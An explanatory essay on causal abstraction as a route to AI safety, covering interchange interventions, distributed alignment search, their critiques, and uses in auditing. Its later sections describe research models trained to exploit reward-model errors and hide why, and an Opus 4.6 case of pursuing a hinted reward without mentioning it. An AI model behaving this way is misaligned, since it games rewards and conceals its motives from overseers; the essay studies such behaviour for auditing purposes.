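# Causal abstraction as a route to AI safety: the case made by Atticus Geiger and the Pr(Ai)²R Group

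## What is the case for causal abstraction as a route to AI safety?

Causal abstraction is a way of checking whether a short, readable algorithm correctly describes what happens inside a neural network. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations, using numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Anyone with a copy of the network can look up these numbers, but they explain very little. A researcher using causal abstraction proposes an algorithm that the network might be following, then changes values inside the network to see whether it responds as the algorithm predicts. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by the causal mechanisms inside it.

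Some researchers hope that causal abstraction will make AI safer. Developers mostly judge a model by testing its behaviour, and tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try. If people could read the algorithm behind the behaviour, they might foresee problems in situations that nobody has tried. People in AI safety use the term "theory of change" for the chain of steps by which a piece of work should achieve its goal. Atticus Geiger, who has done much to develop causal abstraction, does not seem to have set out the whole chain in one place. Parts of it appear in talks, papers and a company post, and the clearest statement of it comes from other people.

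### Geiger and the Pr(Ai)²R Group

Geiger received a PhD in linguistics from Stanford in 2023. On a CV from about 2024, Geiger lists October 2023 as the start of the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, or Pr(Ai)²R Group, and describes it as a remote non-profit that also offers research internships to students internationally. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $737,000 over two years for interpretability research, open-source course materials and a mentorship programme. Geiger writes on a personal website that the group develops the theoretical foundations of interpretability "in order to produce better methods for understanding and controlling artificial intelligence".

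It is doubtful whether the group is still active. Its website still listed Geiger as principal investigator in January 2026, but the CV dates the grant from 2023 to 2025, and Geiger's recent work is affiliated with Goodfire, an interpretability research company. Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* shows that Geiger was already lecturing for the company in autumn 2025. Stanford's spring 2026 course on interpretability lists two instructors, Geiger from Goodfire and Amir Zur from Stanford, who had published under the group's name in 2025. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, a May 2026 paper by Li, Tan and colleagues with Geiger as joint senior author, gives Goodfire as Geiger's only affiliation. Most likely, the research continues at Goodfire and Stanford, and the group exists mainly in name.

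### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a chosen value to see what changes downstream. Similarly, typing a number over the formula in a spreadsheet cell changes the cells that depend on that cell, but not the cells the formula refers to.

Both a network and an algorithm fit this definition. The network is the low-level model, and its variables are its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. The researcher's proposed algorithm is the high-level model, with a few variables whose meaning a person can state. The researcher must also propose which part of the network carries each variable. This proposed match is called the alignment map, a term unrelated to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that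 people intend.

In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, a talk that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI put online, Geiger (2024) explained the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to that partial sum. On the input 1, 2, 3, the partial sum should be 3 and the output 6. On 4, 5, 6, the partial sum should be 9. If the algorithm runs on 1, 2, 3 again, but with the partial sum of 3 replaced by the 9 from the other run, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.

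The researcher then does the same to the network, taking the activations that should carry the partial sum in the 4, 5, 6 run and copying them into the same place in the 1, 2, 3 run. If the network outputs 12, that is evidence that those activations carry the partial sum. If it still outputs 6, they do not. This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention, though many researchers call it activation patching. The copied value is always one that the network produces on some input, not one that the experimenter made up.

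A single swap is weak evidence of what the copied activations carry. In Geiger's example, each number in the second run is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first, so the network would output 12 if the copied activations carried any two of the three numbers. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a post by researchers who developed the method, gives a version in which the first run uses 1, 3, 5. The predicted output is then 14, but it would be 13 if the activations carried the first and third numbers, and 12 if they carried the second and third. Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network when matching interventions on the two always have matching effects.

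### From a readable algorithm to safer AI

The case for safety needs four claims to hold:

1. A much simpler causal model can describe what a network does.
2. Experiments can show whether that description is faithful.
3. A faithful description predicts what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tested.
4. Auditors and developers can use the description to find unsafe reasoning and repair it.

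Geiger has argued at length that simple descriptions exist and that experiments can test them. He has said much less about prediction and auditing, and most of it is conditional.

The idea that neural networks have a simple description comes from comparing them with other complicated systems. In *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, an earlier FAR.AI talk, Geiger (2023) compared them to hurricanes and brains. All of these systems have many small interacting parts, and people understand them by grouping the parts into a few larger quantities that still describe the system faithfully. In *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, slides for the 2026 Stanford course, Geiger made the point with algorithms. We explain a laptop sorting numbers or a person producing speech by the algorithm each carries out, and Geiger extends this to a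 language model generating text.

It is a bet that a large network has a short description covering most of what it does. Such a description may not exist, because nobody built a language model to follow an algorithm the way engineers built the laptop. In the 2024 talk, Geiger called the idea an intuition and remarked that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, never had it.

Researchers look for a simpler description of a network because the low-level causal facts about it do not give people an understanding they can act on. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) concede in *Causal Abstraction*, the main theoretical paper on the method, that in an obvious sense we already know all of those facts, since the network's code and numbers are open to inspection. A simpler description, however, may be a "just-so" story that has no connection to what happens inside the network, which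 is why the researchers emphasize experiments.

Geiger is optimistic because researchers can stop a neural network's computation at any point, change any number exactly and run it again, all cheaply. The mathematics of causal abstraction developed partly around weather and brain data, where even basic interventions are expensive and difficult. For example, nobody can set the air pressure over the Atlantic to a chosen value and rerun the day's weather. In the 2024 talk Geiger called work on neural networks "the first opportunity we have basically in human history" for this kind of reverse engineering. Geiger and colleagues conclude in their theoretical paper that researchers can hold claims about a network's structure to the strictest standard of falsification.

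Full access to a neural network's internals is not enough to understand it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) open *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a paper on the philosophy behind the method, by imagining scientists who could record and alter brain activity without limit. They note that many authors have expected such scientists to remain far from understanding thought. We are in roughly that position with neural networks. An experiment can reject a bad hypothesis, but researchers still have to come up with a good one and know where in the network to look. The Stanford AI Lab post describes the set of possible matches between algorithm and network as "astronomically large", and Geiger and colleagues have since automated much of the search through it.

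Strict testing can also produce discouraging results. In the 2024 talk, Geiger praised Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for putting its hypotheses to real tests, even though Redwood had concluded that interpretability was very hard and did not see it as a viable way forward.

#### Prediction on new inputs

An algorithm specifies what to do even with inputs that nobody has run. If a network follows the algorithm, a person can predict what the network will do with those inputs by working through the algorithm on paper. The philosophical paper by Geiger and colleagues supports this with a general view of explanation: explaining why something happened partly means answering questions about what would have happened had things been different. They argue that computational explanation is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. Their argument describes what a good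 explanation should provide, but it does not show that the explanations found so far provide it.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, states the safety case most explicitly. Its reviewers write that a causal mapping between a network and a readable algorithm would let us "check whether the model is using safe reasoning processes" and predict its behaviour on unseen inputs, instead of relying on behavioural testing alone. They connect the approach with the problem of goals that generalise wrongly out of distribution. A model might behave well on inputs like those in its training but pursue something else on unfamiliar ones, and ordinary tests could miss this. The entry names Geiger among the people doing the work, but the wording is the reviewers' own, and they say that they are not specialists in almost any of the field and spent only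 about two hours on each entry.

Geiger's own account fits this rather awkwardly, because in a 2024 talk Geiger did not recommend causal abstraction as the way to predict what a model will do. Geiger divided the possible benefits of interpretability into prediction, control and understanding. The standard tool for prediction was the probe, a classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's activations, though Geiger suggested that a probe that predicts the model's behaviour might matter more for safety. The tools for control were prompts, further training and steering, which means changing activations while the network runs. Geiger placed causal abstraction under understanding, and did not consider prediction and control the core idea of mechanistic interpretability. Understanding may well improve prediction, however.

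A result on the inputs researchers have tested also doesn't logically guarantee the same result on other inputs. In the form of causal abstraction that matters most here, as Geiger and colleagues note, interventions use only values that actually occur in the network on a given set of inputs. Even a perfect result on that set doesn't establish what happens outside it, where the safety argument most needs help.

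A further difficulty is that an imperfect overall score doesn't show which inputs an explanation fails on. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on a logic puzzle whose answer is "true" if A and B both hold, or if C holds. The model got 99.7% of test cases right. They then examined a place in the network that seemed to carry the final answer, and found an interchange intervention accuracy of about 78%. The swaps worked among inputs where A and B did not both hold. The answer to those inputs depends on C alone, so a place that tracked only C could appear to carry the full answer. The failures involved the remaining inputs.

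#### Audits and repairs

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 post with Geiger first among its seven authors, makes the boldest claim for what understanding models could do for safety. If researchers fully understood both how networks represent information and what they compute with it, they "could know exactly when models will fail", debug them, and audit them with confidence. An audit here is an examination of a model meant to find dangerous or hidden properties before they cause harm. The claim depends almost entirely on achieving that full understanding, and the seven authors call the vision ambitious.

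The Stanford AI Lab post makes a more modest claim and is more specific about the method. The researchers want to explain networks well enough to answer questions such as "Is it safe to deploy?", and they report that a network can answer every test question correctly and still fail interchange interventions. Such a network passes the test with a solution that differs from the intended algorithm. If safety or fairness depends on that algorithm, the interventions have revealed a problem that behavioural testing missed.

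They also describe a repair called interchange intervention training. Developers perform swaps inside the network, use the high-level model to work out the correct output after each swap, and train the network until it gives those outputs. A network trained this way to add would learn to give the right total on ordinary inputs and also to keep the partial sum in a particular place.

When causal abstraction is used this way, someone must write down the right algorithm before diagnosing or repairing the model. That is trivial for adding three numbers, but nobody has a comparable specification of safe reasoning for a model that writes software or gives medical advice. An auditor of such a model would more often have to discover which algorithm it follows and then judge whether that algorithm is safe.

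## How can one test whether a neural network follows a given algorithm?

Before auditors can judge a model by its algorithm, they need to know that the model follows it. One successful swap is weak evidence, as the adding network showed. The theory of causal abstraction specifies the results that all the swaps together would have to produce to establish that the model follows the algorithm.

### The formal condition

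Geiger and colleagues give the condition in their philosophical paper. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

**τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))**

- L is the low-level model (the network), and H is the high-level model (the algorithm).
- i is an intervention on the network, such as overwriting some of its activations.
- Run(L, i) is the list of values that all the network's variables take when it runs under that intervention.
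- τ (tau) translates those values into values of the algorithm's variables.
- ω (omega) translates the intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

The left side means intervening on the network, running it and translating the result. The right side means translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. If the two sides agree for every intervention that ω covers, the translation is exact. For the algorithm to be a causal abstraction of the network, each algorithm variable must also have its own group of network variables, and the groups must not overlap. The description omits network variables that belong to no group.

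### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes two pairs of numbers. The algorithm checks whether the first pair is equal, then whether the second pair is equal, and finally whether those two answers agree. On the input (0, 1, 1, 1), the first pair is unequal and the second is equal, so the result is "disagree".

The network is built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. Its first layer has four of them:

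- u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- u₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and u₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The sum u₁ + u₂ is the size of the difference within the first pair, D₁. Likewise, u₃ + u₄ is D₂, the difference within the second pair. A second layer compares D₁ with D₂, and the output is:

**y = max(0, |D₁ − D₂| − 0.99 D₁ − 0.99 D₂)**

An output of 0 means "agree", and anything larger means "disagree". If inputs are 0 or 1 and exactly one pair is unequal, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both pairs are equal or both are unequal, it is 0. The weights of −0.99 have to be negative, because with +0.99 two unequal pairs would give 1.98 instead of 0.

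The hypothesis is that u₁ and u₂ together encode whether the first pair is equal. To test it, a researcher can run the network on the base input (0, 1, 1, 1), replacing the values of u₁ and u₂ with those from a run on the source input (1, 1, 0, 1).

| Run | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | u₄ | Output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | disagree |
| Source (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | disagree |
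| Base, with u₁ and u₂ from the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | agree |
| Base, with only u₁ from the source | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | disagree |

The algorithm predicts "agree" after the swap, because the first pair now counts as equal and the second pair was already equal. Copying both units makes the network output "agree" too, even though it outputs "disagree" on both original inputs. Copying u₁ alone doesn't change the output, so the hypothesis that u₁ alone carries the variable fails.

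However, that wrong hypothesis would pass many other swaps. The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source. The correct hypothesis passes all 256, but the wrong one still passes 176, an interchange intervention accuracy of 69%. Even copying a part of the network that has no effect would pass 128, because the algorithm predicts no change for half of the combinations.

Large networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers need a graded score. In their main theoretical paper, Geiger and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy as an average over a chosen distribution of interventions. This score compares only the final outputs, whereas the equation covers every variable in the algorithm.

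### Finding variables that many neurons share

A trained network seldom represents each variable in its own group of neurons. For example, the sum of two neurons' activations might represent one variable and their difference another, so overwriting either neuron would change both variables. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the equality task, they could not find groups of neurons that matched the algorithm. They found the match only after rotating the activations, which means describing them along new axes that each mix many neurons.

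Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced a way to learn the rotation in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). This method, distributed alignment search, replaced a brute-force search over groups of neurons. It works as follows:

1. Record the activations at one place in the network for a base input and a source input, and rotate both.
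2. Replace the base's values along a few of the new axes with the source's values.
3. Rotate back to ordinary activations and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the predicted output more likely.

The network's weights stay frozen. If b and s are the base and source activations, and the columns of a matrix R are the chosen axes, the altered activations are b + R(Rᵀs − Rᵀb). Multiplying by Rᵀ gives the position along each axis, and multiplying by R converts the difference between the two positions back into activations. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on new swaps.

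In its first tests, the method found perfect matches for two relations, whether two things are equal and whether one word entails another. But the part of the network that seemed to represent entailment could be split into parts that represented the identities of the words, so a perfect score for one algorithm did not rule out a more detailed one.

Distributed alignment search trains the map and keeps the network fixed, whereas interchange intervention training, the repair described earlier, trains the network and keeps the map fixed.

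### Two studies of language models

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues scaled the method up to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama. They studied how Alpaca decides whether a price lies between two numbers. They found that it follows an algorithm people can interpret, and that the match between model and algorithm held when they changed the inputs and instructions.

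*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which has Geiger as one of three joint senior authors, tests two rival algorithms that Llama-3.1-8B might use to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, so Llama might move six steps around the circle to February. Or it might treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 into February.

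They also tested Llama on similar questions about weekdays and hours, and on ordinary sums. When the number of steps did not exceed one full cycle, Llama answered 82% of the month questions correctly, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. They then used distributed alignment search to find where Llama combines the starting point with the number of steps. Just before one component of layer 18, swapping either of these had the predicted effect more than 95% of the time. Just after it, accuracy for swaps of the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while accuracy for swaps of the answer reached 100%.

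To tell the two algorithms apart, Feucht and colleagues copied activations between tasks. If Llama computes an ordinary sum, copying the activations from the August question into an addition problem should make it output 14. Llama produced the expected sum in over 60% of such swaps, counting answers exactly 100 too high (such as 114), and it never output a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but copying their activations produced different numbers, which is hard to explain if Llama only moves around a circle of twelve. Copying in the other direction also worked, though less reliably for some tasks. For example, the activations for 6 + 8 made Llama output "February". The success rate was at least 40% on all three calendar tasks.

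The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that component. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the component's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%.

This is good evidence that Llama computes the sum, because both algorithms give the same answers to ordinary questions, so only interventions can tell them apart. But it explains only part of how one model answers one kind of question. When Llama got a month question wrong, copying its activations into an addition problem produced the correct sum 63% of the time. Many of its mistakes therefore seem to arise when it converts the sum into a month, and the study does not explain how Llama does that.

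### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Distributed alignment search normally uses only rotations, which are linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a network might store some variables in a more complicated way. But allowing every possible map creates a serious problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

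- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some setting of its activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The authors argue that these conditions are reasonable in practice. A map of unlimited complexity can identify the input from the activations, work out the algorithm's output, and choose activations that produce it, so the map performs the computation attributed to the network.

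Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model.

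Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They even accept that every such network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. A good explanation should help predict what the network will do in new circumstances, and they expect only maps that use the network's own way of handling new inputs to do this. For example, if a network has a general variable for "same or different", it should also take the correct value for unfamiliar objects.

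One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. A map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. Geiger and colleagues' suggestion that the contrived maps are too hard to learn is less convincing. In the equality experiments, this was true of one algorithm, whose maps stayed at around 50% accuracy, but flexible maps for the other two algorithms were nearly perfect.

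The theorem does not refute causal abstraction, but under this reply, high accuracy on familiar inputs is not enough to show that a description is faithful. The four-step case for safety puts faithfulness before prediction, whereas the reply makes successful prediction part of what distinguishes a faithful description from a contrived one. Researchers can still test a description on some new inputs and extrapolate to others.

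There is also no agreed rule for which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the right limits to differ between systems and tasks. They know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, so linear maps are a workable default for now, although small networks trained from scratch have stored variables non-linearly. But Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can itself learn part of the task.

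### Swaps that create unnatural states

Every value copied in an interchange intervention comes from a real run of the network, but the combination of copied and original values may never occur naturally. In the small equality network, suppose the first pair is (0, 1) in the base and (1, 0) in the source, and a researcher copies only u₁. Both u₁ and u₂ are now 1, which no input can produce, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive. The output still matches the algorithm's prediction, so the swap counts as evidence for the wrong hypothesis.

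Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention produce such unnatural states, including a version of distributed alignment search in the Alpaca setting. Some of these states are harmless, because the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. Others activate pathways that are inactive on every natural input. A swap can then produce the predicted output through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use, or change behaviour only in contexts that the researcher didn't test.

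Their partial remedy adds a penalty when the altered activations diverge from natural ones that carry the same variable values. In the Alpaca setting, a small penalty reduced this divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. The penalty does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and their paper gives no general method for distinguishing harmful from harmless divergence.

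### Testing the scores themselves

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty measures on systems whose correct explanations they knew, including a gas, a computer chip and a small transformer. Measures based on interventions were best at separating valid explanations from invalid ones. In six further experiments, they planted a subtle flaw in each explanation, and interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the six flaws.

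The proposed measure, Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six. It also involves disturbing the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, to check that they have no effect. Thirty interventions were enough to expose most of the bad explanations, but the number needed grows in proportion to an error's rarity. This is a drawback for safety, where a failure in one case out of a million may matter. The measure also takes the map as given, so a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

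Scores also depend on which interventions researchers sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee's method puts error bounds on such scores, and the bounds remain valid even if researchers stop early after seeing interim results. The bounds show how precisely researchers have measured a score for a stated set of interventions, but not whether the algorithm captures the network's mechanism.

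## Does a verified mechanism help predict and audit a model's behaviour?

An algorithm that has passed these tests can make AI safer only if people can use it to predict what a model will do, or to find something wrong with the model before it causes harm.

### From mechanism to prediction

A correlation can hold on every input that researchers have collected and then fail on the next one. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, give an example with pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. Image classifiers trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the classifiers disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes in 26% of cases, as often as labels based on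 hue do. Researchers can't distinguish a network that relies on shape from one that relies on hue using unedited pictures of this kind, however many they collect.

A mechanism confirmed by interventions should be a better guide to a model's behaviour, because it also covers combinations of values that never occur in the data. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who solves the equality task on shapes and faces with the general algorithm. If the child can tell up from down, the algorithm should still work when arrows replace the faces. They are also optimistic because people tend to propose short, general algorithms, and there is some evidence that networks start to generalise when algorithmic structure replaces memorised answers in their hidden layers.

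The argument doesn't show that a new input will enter the algorithm correctly. The network has to turn the arrows into the right value of the same variable. If it doesn't, it may use another mechanism, and the verified algorithm no longer describes what the network does. Swaps on familiar inputs can't rule this out.

### A test on unfamiliar inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested the argument directly. Geiger is not an author, although two of the five authors, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts, developed causal abstraction with him. They took variables that researchers had located on ordinary inputs and asked whether these could show when a model's answers to altered inputs were wrong. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. There were five tasks, each with two alterations:

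- **Prices:** say whether a price lies between two numbers. The altered prompts used another currency sign or contained typos.
- **Names:** find the name that appears only once in a sentence. The altered prompts used the names of ancient Chinese poets or rephrased the task as a story.
- **Cities:** name the country a city is in. The altered prompts were in another language or gave examples from a single country.
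- **Multiple choice:** answer exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The altered prompts relabelled the options or added a fifth one, "The correct answer is A".
- **Harry Potter:** pretend not to know the books when asked which book a passage comes from. The altered prompts used longer passages or rephrased the request.

These changes all lowered Llama's accuracy, though none affects how a model should solve the task. On the names task, for example, rephrasing cut accuracy from 98% to 71%.

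The more successful of their two methods is counterfactual simulation. In the names task, the high-level model has a variable that records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose Llama answers a new sentence with the first name. The researchers take the activations that carry this variable from that run and insert them into Llama's runs on sentences it is known to have answered correctly. If Llama used its usual mechanism on the new sentence, each insertion should make it output the first name in the old sentence. The score is the share of insertions that do so, and a low score suggests that the new answer came from some other process. The researchers can compute the score without knowing the right answer to the new sentence.

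Averaging over many old sentences estimates how reliably the variable fixes the output, whatever the rest of the sentence contains:

**P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)]**

Here V is the variable, Y is the output, and B is everything else that the activations at that place represent.

Their second method, value probing, takes less computation. The researchers train a linear classifier to identify the variable's value from the activations that encode it. If the classifier gives no value a high probability, they predict that Llama's answer is wrong.

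They compared both methods with Llama's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer, and with ordinary probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The table shows one alteration for each task, with the score on familiar inputs first and altered inputs second. For confidence, it shows the best of several versions.

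| Task and alteration | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Confidence | Probe on the last word-piece of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, other currency | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 |
| Names, Chinese poets | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 |
| Cities, one-country examples | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 |
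| Multiple choice, extra option | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 |

Knowing the mechanism often gave no advantage on familiar inputs. The ordinary probe did better on the prices and Harry Potter tasks, and confidence did slightly better on multiple choice. On altered inputs, counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten settings and scored 13.84% higher on average than earlier methods. Its score also didn't drop when the cities task got harder. With examples from Vietnam, Llama was right 89% of the time, and counterfactual simulation and the best confidence method both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, Llama's accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence method's score fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

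Unlike ordinary probes, counterfactual simulation also needs no examples of wrong answers. This could matter for safety, where the worst failures may be too rare to collect.

This is good evidence that causal variables carry information that still holds when the wording or format changes. But it supports a weaker kind of prediction than the safety case describes. The researchers must run the model on the new input before they can score its answer, so the method is closer to detecting errors than to predicting behaviour in advance. It also needs a task with a known mechanism and a clear right answer. Predicting whether an answer is correct doesn't establish whether a model will act dangerously, because working instructions for an attack are correct, and a deceptive model may answer every test question correctly.

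Variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but some variables in early layers had strong causal effects and still predicted it poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

### A verified mechanism in a language model

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), on which Geiger is last author, shows how detailed a verified mechanism can be. It examines how language models answer questions about what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee". When asked what Bob believes is in the cup, it should answer "unknown", unless the story says that Bob can see what Carla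 does.

The algorithm they propose has these steps:

1. Label each character, object and drink as first or second in the story.
2. Store the labels of the character and the object alongside the drink that belongs with them.
3. When the question comes, use the labels of its character and object to find the label of the right drink.
4. Use that label to fetch the drink's name.

The researchers call the last two steps lookbacks because the model retrieves information it stored at an earlier point in the text.

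One experiment separates an answer's label from the answer itself. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea" and its label is "first". The researchers copied activations from the end of this prompt into the same place in the original run. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is the right answer in neither run. The algorithm predicts "beer" if those layers carry only the label "first", because beer comes first in the original story. If they carried the answer itself, the result would be "tea".

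The result is convincing, but the task is narrow. The stories follow a template with two characters and two objects, and each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the study does not explain the model's mistakes. The researchers also report finding the mechanism in another set of stories, but they could not establish exactly what information the model retrieves when one character can see another.

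Prakash and colleagues connect the work to safety in their ethics statement, arguing that deception is hard to identify from outputs alone, so it is important to understand its traces inside the network. However, they did not study a model that deceives anyone. A model needs to track beliefs both to mislead a person and to explain something clearly, so finding this mechanism at work would not show that a model was being deceptive.

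### Auditing for a goal nobody has thought of

Prakash and colleagues knew which task the model was performing and could write down an algorithm for it. Auditors looking for a hidden goal don't know what the goal is, and causal abstraction has no step that produces hypotheses. Even with distributed alignment search, someone has to specify the variable first.

The procedure developed by Khanzadeh and colleagues depends heavily on the initial hypotheses. It starts with a set of candidate explanations, picks an intervention for which their predictions differ, and discards those that the result contradicts. It stops when no permitted intervention can separate the remaining explanations, which took an average of 13.6 interventions per image in the digits experiment. Every remaining explanation is then guaranteed to match the network on all permitted interventions, if the true explanation was in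 the initial set. When the aim is to find a hidden goal, the hard part is including the true explanation in that set.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic studied how auditors find a model's hidden goal. They first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of people. The documents described 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal why. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

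Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. Two used sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model and training data | Sparse autoencoder features, and starting the model's reply for it | 31 |
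| 3 | Model and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Starting the model's reply for it, then keyword searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find the goal | Over 70 |

All three successful teams relied on finding the invented documents in the training data, but a real hidden goal may leave no such documents. The first team's speed may also overstate how much interpretability helped. Marks and colleagues later searched the training data by meaning, using the sentence that had led this team to the feature, and one of the invented documents came 20th in the results. Sparse autoencoders did surface the right features in some cases where this kind of search failed, such as when the input was a conversation containing a chocolate recipe.

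More recently, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). AI agents using this tool could identify the same hidden goal without seeing the training data.

The researchers also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. They write that a tool that needs no precise question is valuable because auditors of frontier models start with only vague hypotheses.

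The descriptions sometimes contain false claims, so the researchers suggest using them to generate hypotheses and testing those with other methods. One of their checks was an intervention. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model's own. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often.

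Neither this check nor any of the eight techniques that Marks and colleagues examined is causal abstraction. The closest technique in both projects was steering, which shows that a change inside the model affects its output but does not test a whole algorithm. Auditors could use causal abstraction to test one in the model with the hidden goal. They would propose a variable for what the model expects reward models to prefer, swap its value between prompts that describe different preferences, and compare each answer with the algorithm's prediction. Researchers outside Anthropic could try this on the copy of the model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released as a testbed for auditing techniques (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

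### Can interpretability rule out deception?

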